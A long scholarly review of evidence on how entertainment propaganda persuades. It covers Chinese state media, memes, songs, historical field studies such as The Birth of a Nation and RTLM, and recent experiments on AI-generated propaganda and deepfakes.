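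The researchers asked participants two questions about each clip. If it showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public colleges, for instance, they asked whether Sanders had really said so and whether the participant agreed that public colleges should be free. Video was better than text at convincing people that the event had happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. Its advantage in changing their opinions was only 0.08 and 0.11. The largest advantage for any clip on opinion was smaller than the smallest on belief. Text itself moved opinions by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with nothing, so roughly half of video's effect on opinions came from information that a transcript could also convey.

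Video's advantage over text is larger for belief than for opinions. It therefore helps a fake Euronews report, which depends on being believed, more than a Lego film, which can only benefit from the smaller effect on opinions. Even that effect may be overestimated, because the comparison was with a transcript, which is dull to read, and a well-written article might have persuaded more people. Most of the clips Wittenberg and colleagues used were also advertisements, so they tested the medium rather than entertainment.

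### Chinese propaganda at home

In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese online piecework site. A comparison group read no propaganda, and three other groups each read a different real example. The first read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping's visit to state media by an editor at Xinhua, the official news agency, with a photograph of a slogan that began "Central Television is surnamed Party". The second read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third read that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which many Chinese internet users had mocked.

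Huang combined five questions about China and its government into an index with a range of five points. The poem lowered it by 0.31 points and the editorial by 0.20, while the gala report had no detectable effect. Across all three groups, the drop was 0.19 points, or about 4 percent of that range. Readers also became more interested in moving abroad. Their willingness to join a protest, which Huang measured with the common code word "collective walk", fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

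Willingness to protest fell by a similar amount among readers of the gala report, whose opinions had barely changed. This fits the theory that propaganda can signal the state's strength without persuading anyone, although the estimates for single groups are imprecise. The poem's failure suggests that putting a message in verse does not make it soft propaganda if the flattery is obvious, but Huang did not test any soft propaganda for comparison.

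In the experiments reported in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts. The videos focused on foreign violations of China's sovereignty, and each had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views. They made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers also became more likely to sign a petition demanding that Japan apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the videos did not change their opinion of the government's performance or their stated willingness to protest.

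The videos increased hostility to foreigners without increasing approval of the government. This does not show that soft propaganda works better than hard propaganda, because the two studies also used different subjects. Huang's texts mostly praised leaders or attacked a domestic critic, while Mattingly and Yao's videos stirred up grievances against foreigners, which many viewers probably already shared. Newscasts were among the videos that worked, so the subject may have mattered more than the entertaining format.

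The effect of propaganda can also depend on what the state has said before. *Twisted tongue* describes a survey experiment from December 2022, when China was abandoning its strict COVID-19 controls after protests. Hard propaganda in favour of reopening became less effective at deterring protest because it strengthened respondents' belief that the protesters had been right. Soft propaganda that contradicted the earlier line lowered respondents' opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic. The finding suggests a risk for any campaign that has to reverse its message, but "soft" here describes the rhetoric, so it does not apply directly to songs or dramas.

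Short videos can also change what people think others believe. In September 2023, the Chinese government invited public comments on a law against "harming national sentiments", and videos supporting it flooded Douyin, China's version of TikTok. During the consultation, Fisman, Li and Miao ran an experiment with 2,122 people, reported in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*. The videos they used were either nationalist or critical, and either emotional or calm. The videos changed both how intolerant participants were and how intolerant they thought other people were. Their beliefs about others' intolerance predicted who would speak up. This supports the theory of perceived norms, which the meta-analysis of stories could not properly test because only eight studies measured norms.

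Zhang and Liu reported that soft propaganda on Chinese social media did not increase engagement, political knowledge or emotional attachment to the government. They drew on seven million posts and two large randomised experiments, but the finding deserves caution because the paper was taken down from the Harvard-Yenching Institute's website in January 2026.

### Chinese propaganda abroad

In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) showed people in 19 countries real messages from the Chinese and American governments. The Chinese messages persuaded viewers that China's political and economic model was superior.

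The TikTok experiment by Incerti and colleagues had the opposite result for state media. Among Americans who could skip clips, being assigned a feed with state-media videos lowered favourability towards China by 0.09 on a four-point scale, while a feed with pro-China influencers raised it by 0.21. State media also made viewers more upset. The choice of clips may explain the difference from the 19-country study, because many of the state-media videos that did worst criticised the United States or showed Chinese troops marching in Moscow, which seems unlikely to appeal to Americans.

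The influencer clips that did best were mostly about cities, trains and electric cars. They also included a traditional dance and a Chinese influencer impersonating Donald Trump while eating a persimmon cake in Starbucks. These rankings are unreliable because each participant saw several clips, so the effect of one could spill over into the estimate for another. The worst-performing clip of all showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road. This is not an inflammatory subject, and the clip's low score may be due more to the state-media clips shown around it than to its own content.

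### Jokes, satire and memes

Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested their theory of humour using comedians' material about social issues. People who found the material funnier liked the comedian more, paid closer attention and argued less with the message. They were also more likely to dismiss it as a joke, and the humour did not clearly make the message more persuasive that day. These are correlations between participants' own ratings, so agreeing with a comedian may have made the routine seem funnier.

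A joke that people dismiss could still persuade them later, which is known as a sleeper effect. But experiments with other reasons for distrust, such as an unreliable source, suggest that this happens only in fairly specific conditions. The message and the reason for dismissing it must both have a strong effect at first, and people must think about the message. The sleeper effect is also larger when people learn the reason after the message. A political meme rarely meets these conditions, since people know from the start that it is a joke. A funny, carefully argued video would be a better candidate if people learned only afterwards who sponsored it.

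Satire seems able to damage a politician's image. Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris reported in 2006 that American students who watched jokes about George W. Bush and John Kerry on *The Daily Show* rated both candidates more negatively. The students also became more cynical about elections and the news media, but more confident that they understood politics. These effects could help a foreign sponsor spread distrust even if no viewer switched candidates.

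People can find a joke funny and still miss its intended point. In a 2009 study, Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of *The Colbert Report*, whose host played a conservative pundit to mock conservatives. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he meant what he said. The study did not measure persuasion.

Memes have received much less rigorous testing. In a 2020 study, Heidi Huntington found that people judged political memes less persuasive than non-political ones and felt more aversion to them. They scrutinised the arguments in memes less than those in essays, which a propagandist would want. But people who agreed with a meme scrutinised it least and thought it most effective. These findings fit the view that memes mainly please existing supporters. They do not establish whether memes change anyone's opinion,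 because people may misjudge how persuasive a meme is.

### Songs

Even fewer experiments have tested political songs. In *Does the Music Matter?* (2012), LaMarre, Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Gregory Hoplamazian played background music to fewer than 150 white American students for several minutes, then asked them to divide university funding among student groups. Some heard Top 40 pop, some mainstream rock, and some rock by white-power bands. Students who heard pop split the money roughly equally between white, Black, Arab American and Latino groups. Those who heard mainstream rock gave the white group about 35 percent, and those who heard white-power rock gave it about 40 percent.

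The mainstream rock had no racist message, so its apparent effect cannot have come from persuasive lyrics. A more likely explanation is that white students associated the genre with their own group, which made them more aware of that identity when they divided the money. If so, a song could influence its audience partly through its style, and social identity theory would describe the process better than transportation does.

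The experiment compared kinds of music and did not include a speech making the same point, so it cannot show that songs persuade better than arguments. The sample was small and included only students. Each student heard the music only once, so the experiment did not test repetition, the main theoretical advantage of songs. To study that, researchers would have to let people replay a song for weeks and compare them with people who repeatedly heard a similar song without the political claim.

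### What forced viewing cannot show about a feed

Most of these experiments required participants to watch, read or listen. Moyer-Gusé expects enjoyment to overcome avoidance, but the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled could not test this, because none both compared a story with a plain message and let people avoid either one. Participants did tend to enjoy stories more than plain messages, which weakly supports Moyer-Gusé's expectation.

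A song can persuade more people than a speech even if it persuades a smaller share of its listeners. If 100 of 10,000 users listen to a minister's speech that persuades 4 percent of its listeners, and 1,000 listen to a song that persuades 2 percent, the speech wins over four people and the song 20. A survey that made everyone listen would rank the speech higher. David Rand, one of the researchers who compared video with text, similarly said in an interview quoted by MIT News that video might catch more attention as people scroll, and so reach a wider audience, without being more persuasive in itself.

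Letting people choose what to watch can also reduce an effect. Naoki Egami and colleagues, whose work Incerti and colleagues built on, found that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN was most persuasive to the people least likely to choose to watch it. Those who did choose it already tended to like China. An experiment that makes everyone watch therefore gives a misleading picture of CGTN's effect on its actual audience.

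Incerti and colleagues randomly assigned 20 percent of participants to watch every clip and let the others skip. Influencers raised favourability towards China by 0.17 points among those who had to watch and by 0.21 among those who could skip, so forced viewing did not inflate the effect. Participants under 30 watched an average of 19 percent of each influencer clip, compared with 32 percent among older participants, even though young people are TikTok's heaviest users.

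This copy of TikTok was still more favourable to the influencers than the real one. Participants had to spend four minutes in a feed that the researchers had stocked with pro-China videos, which are relatively rare in ordinary feeds. But the researchers had told everyone beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, which may have put some of them on guard. They measured opinions straight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the change lasted until the next day.

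A survey can also underestimate the effect of a clip in a feed, because it usually leaves out friends who share the clip, a soundtrack that returns under other videos, and thousands of approving comments. These could matter if entertainment works through repetition or perceived norms. But a survey also leaves out rival messages and other distractions, and direct comparisons suggest that this omission matters more, at least for stories. Anna Wilke, Donald Green and Benjamin Tan found that the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions than in the field.

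## Field studies of films, television, radio and social media memes

Survey experiments mostly measure what people say minutes after a clip ends. Studies of real releases and broadcasts can measure what whole towns did months or years later, such as how they voted or whether they formed a branch of the Ku Klux Klan. But researchers seldom get to choose who watches, so they rely on accidental differences in who did.

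### How uneven coverage makes a comparison possible

People who choose to watch a propaganda film probably differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the film's effect. Researchers can instead compare places that a broadcast signal reaches with places it misses for reasons unrelated to their politics. For example, a hill may block the signal to one of two villages in the same district that lie at the same height and the same distance from a transmitter. If the villages are otherwise alike, a later difference between them probably comes from the broadcasts. Researchers can also use release dates. If a film arrives in one county in March and in the next in October, they can check whether each county changes when the film arrives. Both methods fail if the film or signal went mainly to places that were already different, such as richer ones. To guard against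 this, researchers check that the places looked alike beforehand and that an unrelated film or station had no similar effect. They usually estimate the average effect of being able to receive a programme, including on people who never watched or listened.

### *The Birth of a Nation* and the Klan

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), a three-hour silent drama about the American Civil War and its aftermath, showed Black men as sexual predators and the Klan as heroic rescuers. About ten million Americans saw it within two years, roughly a fifth of white adults. It was a commercial film, so it is evidence about the power of entertainment, not state campaigns. Because it needed special projectors and a live orchestra, distributors took it from town to town for nearly five years, and it reached just over 600 counties.

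Ang (2023), in a paper also called *The Birth of a Nation*, used old newspaper advertisements to work out when the film reached each county. The rates of lynchings and race riots each rose about fourfold in the month after it arrived. These events were rare, and only 15 of the counties that showed the film had either in the following year. By the usual test, chance alone would produce a jump in riots this large about 30 percent of the time. The evidence on lynchings is stronger. Ang gave counties random arrival dates 500 times, and only two of those trials produced as large a jump in lynchings as the real dates. *Mickey*, a hugely popular 1918 comedy, had no such effect.

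The film may also have helped to revive the Klan, which had died out in the 1870s. William Simmons refounded it six months after the premiere and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta. By 1930, Klan chapters had formed in 56 percent of the counties that showed the film and 25 percent of the others. These counties differed in other ways, so Ang compared counties that already had a theatre in 1914 with those that did not. The film was much more likely to visit counties with theatres, and Ang argues that theatres had no other connection with the Klan. Using theatres as an instrumental variable, Ang estimated that the film raised a county's chance of getting a chapter by 66 percentage points. In Kansas, where the governor banned the film, counties with theatres were no more likely than others to get a chapter.

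An effect of 66 points is hard to accept at face value, since it is twice the raw difference between the two groups. Ang attributes the gap partly to screenings missing from the newspaper record and partly to distributors favouring affluent cities where the Klan recruited poorly. The theatres are a bigger worry, because a town that could support one in 1914 probably also had meeting halls and civic clubs that a Klan organiser could use. Ang adjusted for population, newspapers, railways, literacy and other factors, but these adjustments can't cover everything, and the Kansas check relies on a single state.

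Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, challenged Ang's claims about racial violence and the Klan, and the claim that the same counties have more hate groups and hate crimes today. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, independently compiled a list of screenings and found that the film made public language more patriotic and increased military enlistment. Ang's results also hold when calculated from their list. This supports the accuracy of the screening dates and places, but it doesn't address the concern about theatres.

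Ang found that the film changed organised behaviour but had little effect on how people voted at the time, and this contrast is informative even if the true effect was much smaller. The new Klan copied its costume from the film. White robes and burning crosses both appear on screen and became the new Klan's trademarks, though the original Klan had no standard white robe and never burned crosses. The estimated effect on chapters was more than twice as large in counties where few people belonged to a church, which suggests that the film helped sympathisers find one another where they had few existing networks. This fits the theories about group identity and participation better than the idea that a story quietly changes its audience's opinions.

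### Entertainment television and votes for Berlusconi

Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s, showing only entertainment with no political message. Berlusconi did not run for office until 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that could receive the network early with places that got it later, and found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994. The difference lasted for five elections. An early draft, *Voting Alone?* (2013), put it at one to two percentage points for towns that had the signal before 1985. The party won about 21 percent of the national vote in 1994, so the advantage was modest but useful.

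The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had grown up with the channels were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on measures of cognitive skill. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. This explanation does not easily fit the elderly, who had finished school long before. They may have grown fond of the network and kept watching when it later began to broadcast news.

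The main difficulty is identifying what caused the result. It could be the low quality of the programmes, the time they took from reading or civic life, loyalty to a familiar brand, or the values the shows conveyed. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, favour the last of these and argue that regulators who care about pluralism should look at entertainment as well as news. None of these explanations involves hiding a message in a story, so the case is weak evidence for transportation theory. It would also be a poor model for a campaign planner, who would have to broadcast entertainment to a country every evening for a decade before the first vote.

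### The radio station RTLM in the Rwandan genocide

Hutu extremists set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. It quickly became the country's most popular station by offering pop music, phone-ins and gossip, and its presenters mixed in jokes and abuse about the Tutsi minority. After President Habyarimana was assassinated in April 1994, the station urged listeners to kill Tutsis and sometimes broadcast where to find them. At least 500,000 people died in the genocide.

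Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence in the Rwandan genocide the radio station RTLM caused. Rwanda is hilly, so neighbouring villages often had very different reception. He used mapping software to predict the signal in 1,065 villages and compared villages in the same commune, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Villages with full coverage had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than those with none. Few villages had close to full coverage, though, and a more typical difference in reception (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions.

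Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 of some 510,000 prosecutions nationwide, or 10 percent, to RTLM. The share for militia violence was 29 percent, mostly from villages near those with good reception rather than the listeners' own villages. Better reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so radio in itself does not explain the result. RTLM had less effect in communes where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school.

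The comparison with Radio Rwanda does not separate the effects of RTLM's entertainment and incitement, because villages that received the station received both. The music probably helped attract listeners, but what was said between the records more likely explains why some of them killed. That included the clear signal that the government would reward killers and treat those who refused as traitors. RTLM also played songs by the popular musician Simon Bikindi. An international tribunal later convicted him of inciting genocide for calls to kill that he made over a vehicle's loudspeaker, not for the songs.

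Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that a signal map is a poor guide to who was listening. Rwandans carried radios to work, often on slopes with better reception than at home, and gathered at houses and bars to listen. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, also ran Yanagizawa-Drott's model with and without the reception data. Given two random villages, the model correctly identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time with the data and 64.5 percent without it.

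The point about listening habits is fair, but if reception is only a rough measure of listening, the estimate will usually be too small, unless the errors happen to follow the pattern of violence. The prediction test is also harsh, because a cause of a tenth of the violence might barely help to rank villages that differ in dozens of other ways. The test does show that the estimate depends on fairly small differences. A separate study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes instead of villages and found no significant link between the station's coverage and killing.

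In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. About 85 percent of the 176 who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said that officials, neighbours or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also noted that most of the worst surviving broadcasts date from after mid-May, when most of the killing was over, although only four of the 34 available transcripts definitely come from the first month.

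Perpetrators might lie, or might not know what had influenced them. But their answers are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If the station emboldened a few local leaders, who then went from house to house and into neighbouring villages, most of the men they recruited could truthfully say that radio was not why they took part. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks, though they may already have been the most extreme men. RTLM probably made the genocide somewhat worse, mainly by mobilising people who then mobilised others.

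### A reconciliation soap opera

Ten years after the genocide, the charity LaBenevolencija used Rwandan radio to promote reconciliation. Its soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") followed two fictional communities that fall out over land, and a young couple from opposite sides who start a peace movement. Censors would have blocked any direct mention of Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was hard to miss.

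Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, assigned the programme at random, which the other researchers in this section could not do. For a year, some communities listened to *Musekeweya* in groups and others listened to a soap opera about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about the causes of violence or trauma, but it changed perceived norms, such as whether people thought Rwandans should marry across group lines or speak up when they disagree.

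*Musekeweya* also changed behaviour. At the end of the study, the researchers gave each community a stereo and recordings of the programme to share. Listeners to the health programme tended to hand them to a local official without much discussion, while *Musekeweya* listeners argued about what to do with them and more often decided to manage them together.

The main weakness is that Paluck assigned whole communities, and only about a dozen of them, so a few unusually outspoken ones could have influenced the result. Listeners may also have learned which answers the researchers wanted to hear, although that should have affected their stated beliefs as much as their stated norms. Because both groups heard a soap opera, the experiment shows the effect of the content, not the format.

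In 2010, Paluck reported a follow-up experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which some listeners to a similar soap opera also heard a talk show that encouraged them to discuss it. These listeners became less tolerant and less willing to help people from groups they disliked. Group discussion seemed to help the Rwandan programme, but it can apparently also give people a chance to air their grievances.

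### The Internet Research Agency's memes

The Russian accounts that posed as Americans in 2016 had far less control over their audience. The most detailed account of their material is *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (2018), which Renée DiResta and colleagues wrote for the US Senate Intelligence Committee using data from the platforms. It covers about 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts, 61,500 Facebook posts and 1,100 YouTube videos.

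Much of this was not obviously political. The agency built audiences around identities such as being Black, Christian, Texan or a veteran, using jokes, inspirational quotes and pictures that people might share to express pride. One account began by posting Kermit the Frog memes and later became "Army of Jesus". Only 18 percent of the Instagram posts, 7 percent of the Facebook posts and 6 percent of the tweets mentioned Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton by name. The agency also mixed in more partisan material, including a picture of Satan arm-wrestling Jesus and saying that if he wins, so does Clinton.

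Instagram was the agency's best platform for images. DiResta and colleagues counted 187 million likes, comments and other engagements there, compared with 77 million on Facebook. They also found that the agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and that some of its posts urged them to stay at home on election day or vote for a minor candidate. The agency occasionally drew people to protests in person. In May 2016 one of its Facebook pages called a protest against an Islamic centre in Houston while another called a rally in the centre's defence, and small crowds turned up for both.

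These figures describe production and distribution. Two studies tried to measure effects, and both looked at Twitter.

Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who regularly used Twitter twice, in October and November 2017, and matched their answers with Twitter's records of who had interacted with the agency's accounts. Over that month, interacting with the accounts had no substantial effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour, including how people felt about the other party. The people who interacted most used Twitter heavily, had a strong interest in politics and belonged to networks that already shared their views. But only a few dozen respondents interacted with the accounts between the two surveys. The study also took place a year after the election and left out independents, who might be easier to influence.

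Eady and colleagues studied the 2016 election itself and also found no sign that exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns changed attitudes or votes. The polling company YouGov surveyed their respondents in April and October 2016 and again after the vote, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), a New York University summary.

Such a study could miss large effects because exposure was so concentrated. The 1 percent of respondents who received most of the Russian posts were only about 15 people. As a rough guide, a comparison between them and everyone else would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.7 standard deviations, which is enormous for political persuasion. Taking people's earlier answers into account might bring that down to 0.4. Splitting the sample into equal halves with more and less exposure would lower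 it to about 0.15, but even that is larger than the average of 0.11 that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories in field experiments. For vote choice, the equal split could detect a difference of about seven percentage points before any adjustment, while Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one point each.

Neither study can rule out a small effect. But exposure was concentrated in a small group, which weakens the statistics and also makes a large effect on the election result unlikely. To shift the national vote by half a point through the most exposed 1 percent alone, the agency would have had to change the votes of half of them, and many were strong Republicans who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

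Damian Ruck and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019. They found that when the agency's tweets gained 25,000 more retweets in a week, Trump's poll numbers tended to be about one point higher the following week, even after adjusting for the popularity of his own tweets. Clinton's numbers showed no similar pattern. The study compared weeks rather than people, so a news story that excited Trump's supporters could have raised both the retweets and the polls. It would also be odd for the tweets to move national polls by a point when most users in Eady and colleagues' sample saw hardly any. Eady and colleagues' study of individuals is better evidence on this question, even though few people in it were heavily exposed.

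The bigger gap in the research is that no study has matched exposure to the Internet Research Agency's Instagram memes, which drew most of the engagement, with changes in individuals' opinions or turnout. Turnout among Black Americans fell from about 67 percent in 2012 to 60 percent in 2016. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot and tighter voting rules in some states are more obvious explanations than Russian memes. Still, if the Twitter studies missed an effect, it was most plausibly that of the Instagram memes on Black turnout, and the data needed to test this are probably now out of reach.

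### Why broadcasts seem to do more than feeds

The effects of the broadcasts look large compared with the null results on Twitter. The most obvious reason is that audiences had much more exposure. *The Birth of a Nation* ran for three hours with a live orchestra, and Ang estimates that about two-thirds of white native-born men in the counties that showed it saw it. In Eady and colleagues' study, the typical user received almost no Russian posts.

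The broadcasters also had little competition. Few Americans had seen a long feature film in 1915, and radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. RTLM had rivals, including the BBC, but it was the most popular station and broadcast the views of the people in power. On Twitter, Russian memes appeared among posts that contradicted them, mocked them or were unrelated. A state that controls its own media can face almost as little competition at home, but not in another country's feeds.

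The length of exposure matters too. Mediaset's early viewers had several more years of its programmes than later viewers, and Paluck's listeners followed the same characters for a year. Eady and colleagues tracked users for about eight months, and Bail and colleagues for one month. If memes work by gradually becoming familiar, as the theory of repetition suggests, a month is too short to detect their effect.

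People's prior views seem to limit the influence of both broadcasts and social media posts. Danning cites research by Maja Adena and colleagues, who found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong and reduced them where it had been weak. This suggests that broadcasts can backfire, but they reach sceptics and the undecided as well as supporters, whereas the Russian posts went mostly to people who already agreed. A recommendation system that shows clips to people who don't follow the account might reach a more mixed audience than Twitter did in 2016, though it would also stop showing clips that people skip.

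Part of the contrast comes from research methods. Researchers tend to study broadcasts that were already notorious, so these cases probably overstate the effect of an average film or station. The broadcast studies also compare whole places, so they capture listeners' influence on people who never heard the broadcast. In Rwanda this spillover accounted for more militia violence than direct listening did. The Twitter studies compare individuals, so if an exposed user persuaded an unexposed one, the two would look alike and the effect would not show up in the results.

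Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when anti-refugee posts increased on the Facebook page of the German far-right party AfD, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link weakened or disappeared during local internet faults and Facebook outages, which reduced exposure by accident. The study compared places instead of individuals. But the AfD is a large domestic party with a committed following, which Russia's Internet Research Agency could only imitate with invented Texans and Christians.

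## Experiments with AI-made videos, songs and memes

Experiments on AI-made material are newer than the studies of broadcasts and human-made clips. Researchers have run many experiments on realistic fake videos of politicians and a few on humour, but apparently none on political songs.

### The text baseline

In a 2024 study, Josh Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to write articles modelled on real foreign propaganda. The articles persuaded American readers almost as well as the originals. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (2025) tested articles that a campaign had actually published. They came from DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and started using AI tools partway through its existence. The researchers showed people its articles about Ukraine from before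 and after the change, and found that the AI-assisted ones were still persuasive.

Later experiments tested AI persuasion in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, and AI models changed their political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. The comparison group chatted about a non-political subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion over a longer period. The researchers recruited 4,423 registered voters in three American states and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week on a chat platform. The persuasion had little effect. Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the result, since 81 percent of each group answered the final survey.

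These conversations are a poor model for songs and memes, which cannot respond to objections. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a meme campaign in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Campaigns often post the same message from many accounts, and readers who notice the identical wording may realise that the accounts are coordinated. Dash and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise this repetition by having GPT-3.5 reword posts from two American campaigns, which claimed that the 2020 election was stolen and that elites had used the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. The reworded posts had a 44 percent more varied vocabulary but kept nearly the same meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people identical posts, reworded posts or a control set.

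Neither the identical nor the reworded posts significantly increased belief in the claims overall. People who saw reworded posts estimated public agreement with the campaign's broad claim 1.7 points higher than the control group did (95 percent interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical posts raised the estimate by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of post could also be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that rewording helps. The two kinds differed more clearly in sharing, as people were less willing to share identical posts than control posts, while reworded posts had no detectable effect.

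The result somewhat supports the theory that propaganda works by changing perceived norms. A campaign could use a generator to turn one slogan into fifty songs or cartoons, which the audience might mistake for the work of fifty independent supporters. This would be worth testing, because people may notice a repeated joke sooner than a repeated opinion.

### Can people tell?

Deezer (2025), a French streaming service that promotes its own AI-detection tool, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants listened to three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97 percent failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock tracks, two made with AI tools and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

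The 97 percent failure rate is suspiciously high. If participants had to classify all three tracks correctly, about one in eight would have passed by guessing. A pass rate of 3 percent suggests that at least one track misled them, perhaps because an AI singer sounded human or the old recording sounded artificial. With only three tracks, one unusual choice could account for most of the result. The survey shows that AI songs can pass as human, but not that a typical one would fool 97 percent of people.

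*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a blind test in which people heard one human-made and one AI-made song and tried to pick out the AI one. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired songs at random, but could tell the difference when the two songs were very similar. Random pairs are closer to ordinary listening, since someone who comes across a war song on TikTok has no matching human version to compare it with.

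People are also poor at spotting realistic fake videos. In an older experiment summarised in CESS Nuffield's *The Independent reports a work by CESS Researcher*, participants knew that one of five videos was altered, but 78 percent failed to pick it out, close to the 80 percent expected from random guessing. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, asked viewers to rate how likely a video was to be a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). Without a warning, viewers gave a deepfake an average rating of 0.27 and the real version 0.33.

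In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), British participants were more likely to think an AI-generated woman was fake when she spoke with a British accent than with an Indian one. The researchers suggest that people notice errors more easily in a familiar accent. If so, foreign operations that use AI voices to impersonate locals may be easier to detect than those whose speakers sound foreign. However, the accent effect was an unexpected finding from a single experiment.

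### The missing experiments on songs

No published experiment appears to have played people AI-made political songs and measured whether their political attitudes changed. Existing studies of AI music have examined other questions. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 people rated 18 excerpts after being told that AI had composed them, that they came from film soundtracks, or that they had to guess which were AI-made. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) compared listeners' emotions and preferences when AI and human music had correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. Such designs can test whether a label reduces enjoyment, which matters if people replay songs they like, but they can't show whether a listener who enjoys a patriotic song comes to agree with its message.

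A thesis on AI-made political media, *Seeing and Hearing*, found that people trusted audio more than video or images. This finding is more relevant to faked recordings of politicians than to songs, because a song's effect does not depend on listeners believing that an event took place. To test a song's political effect, researchers could compare it with a spoken version of the lyrics and with a non-political song from the same generator.

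### Are AI memes as funny?

Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, asked people to write captions for well-known meme pictures on the themes of work, food and sport. About half worked alone and half could use a chatbot running GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. A second group of 98 people then rated 150 memes from each source.

On average, raters found the AI's memes funnier, more creative and more shareable than those of people working alone. People who used the chatbot came up with more ideas and reported less effort, but the memes they chose were no better. The AI's advantage came mainly from memes about work, with no significant differences for food or sport. The advantage was also small. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the source of a meme accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how funny raters found it.

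People wrote most of the four funniest memes. This may matter more to a campaign than how funny the average meme is, since a campaign can generate hundreds and post only the best. But four memes are too few to establish that people are better at writing the funniest ones, and newer models may have improved. The human competitors were online workers with five minutes to think, and a party's social media team should do better.

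None of the memes were political. A joke about a dull meeting works for raters from 29 countries, but political jokes often depend on knowing a particular scandal or a community's slang. AI could have more trouble with those, especially when a foreign sponsor doesn't know the audience well enough to recognise a bad joke.

Evidence on political memes comes from engagement data rather than experiments. *The Meme Is the Message* analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US election. Meme format predicted engagement better than whether AI had made the image, but AI-made memes got an additional boost. Because the data are observational, popular accounts or more striking subjects might explain the pattern.

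### AI video compared with text

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared four ways of presenting the same kind of foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long plain text and a short text. The video affected emotions and policy preferences no more than the long plain text and slightly less than the text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the strongest effect. The video and both long texts had more effect than the short text.

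Video has more of an advantage over text when the content is a fake scandal. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), 2,085 people saw fabricated evidence that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Videos damaged the politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for them, but text did not. Videos made with simple editing were as harmful as AI deepfakes.

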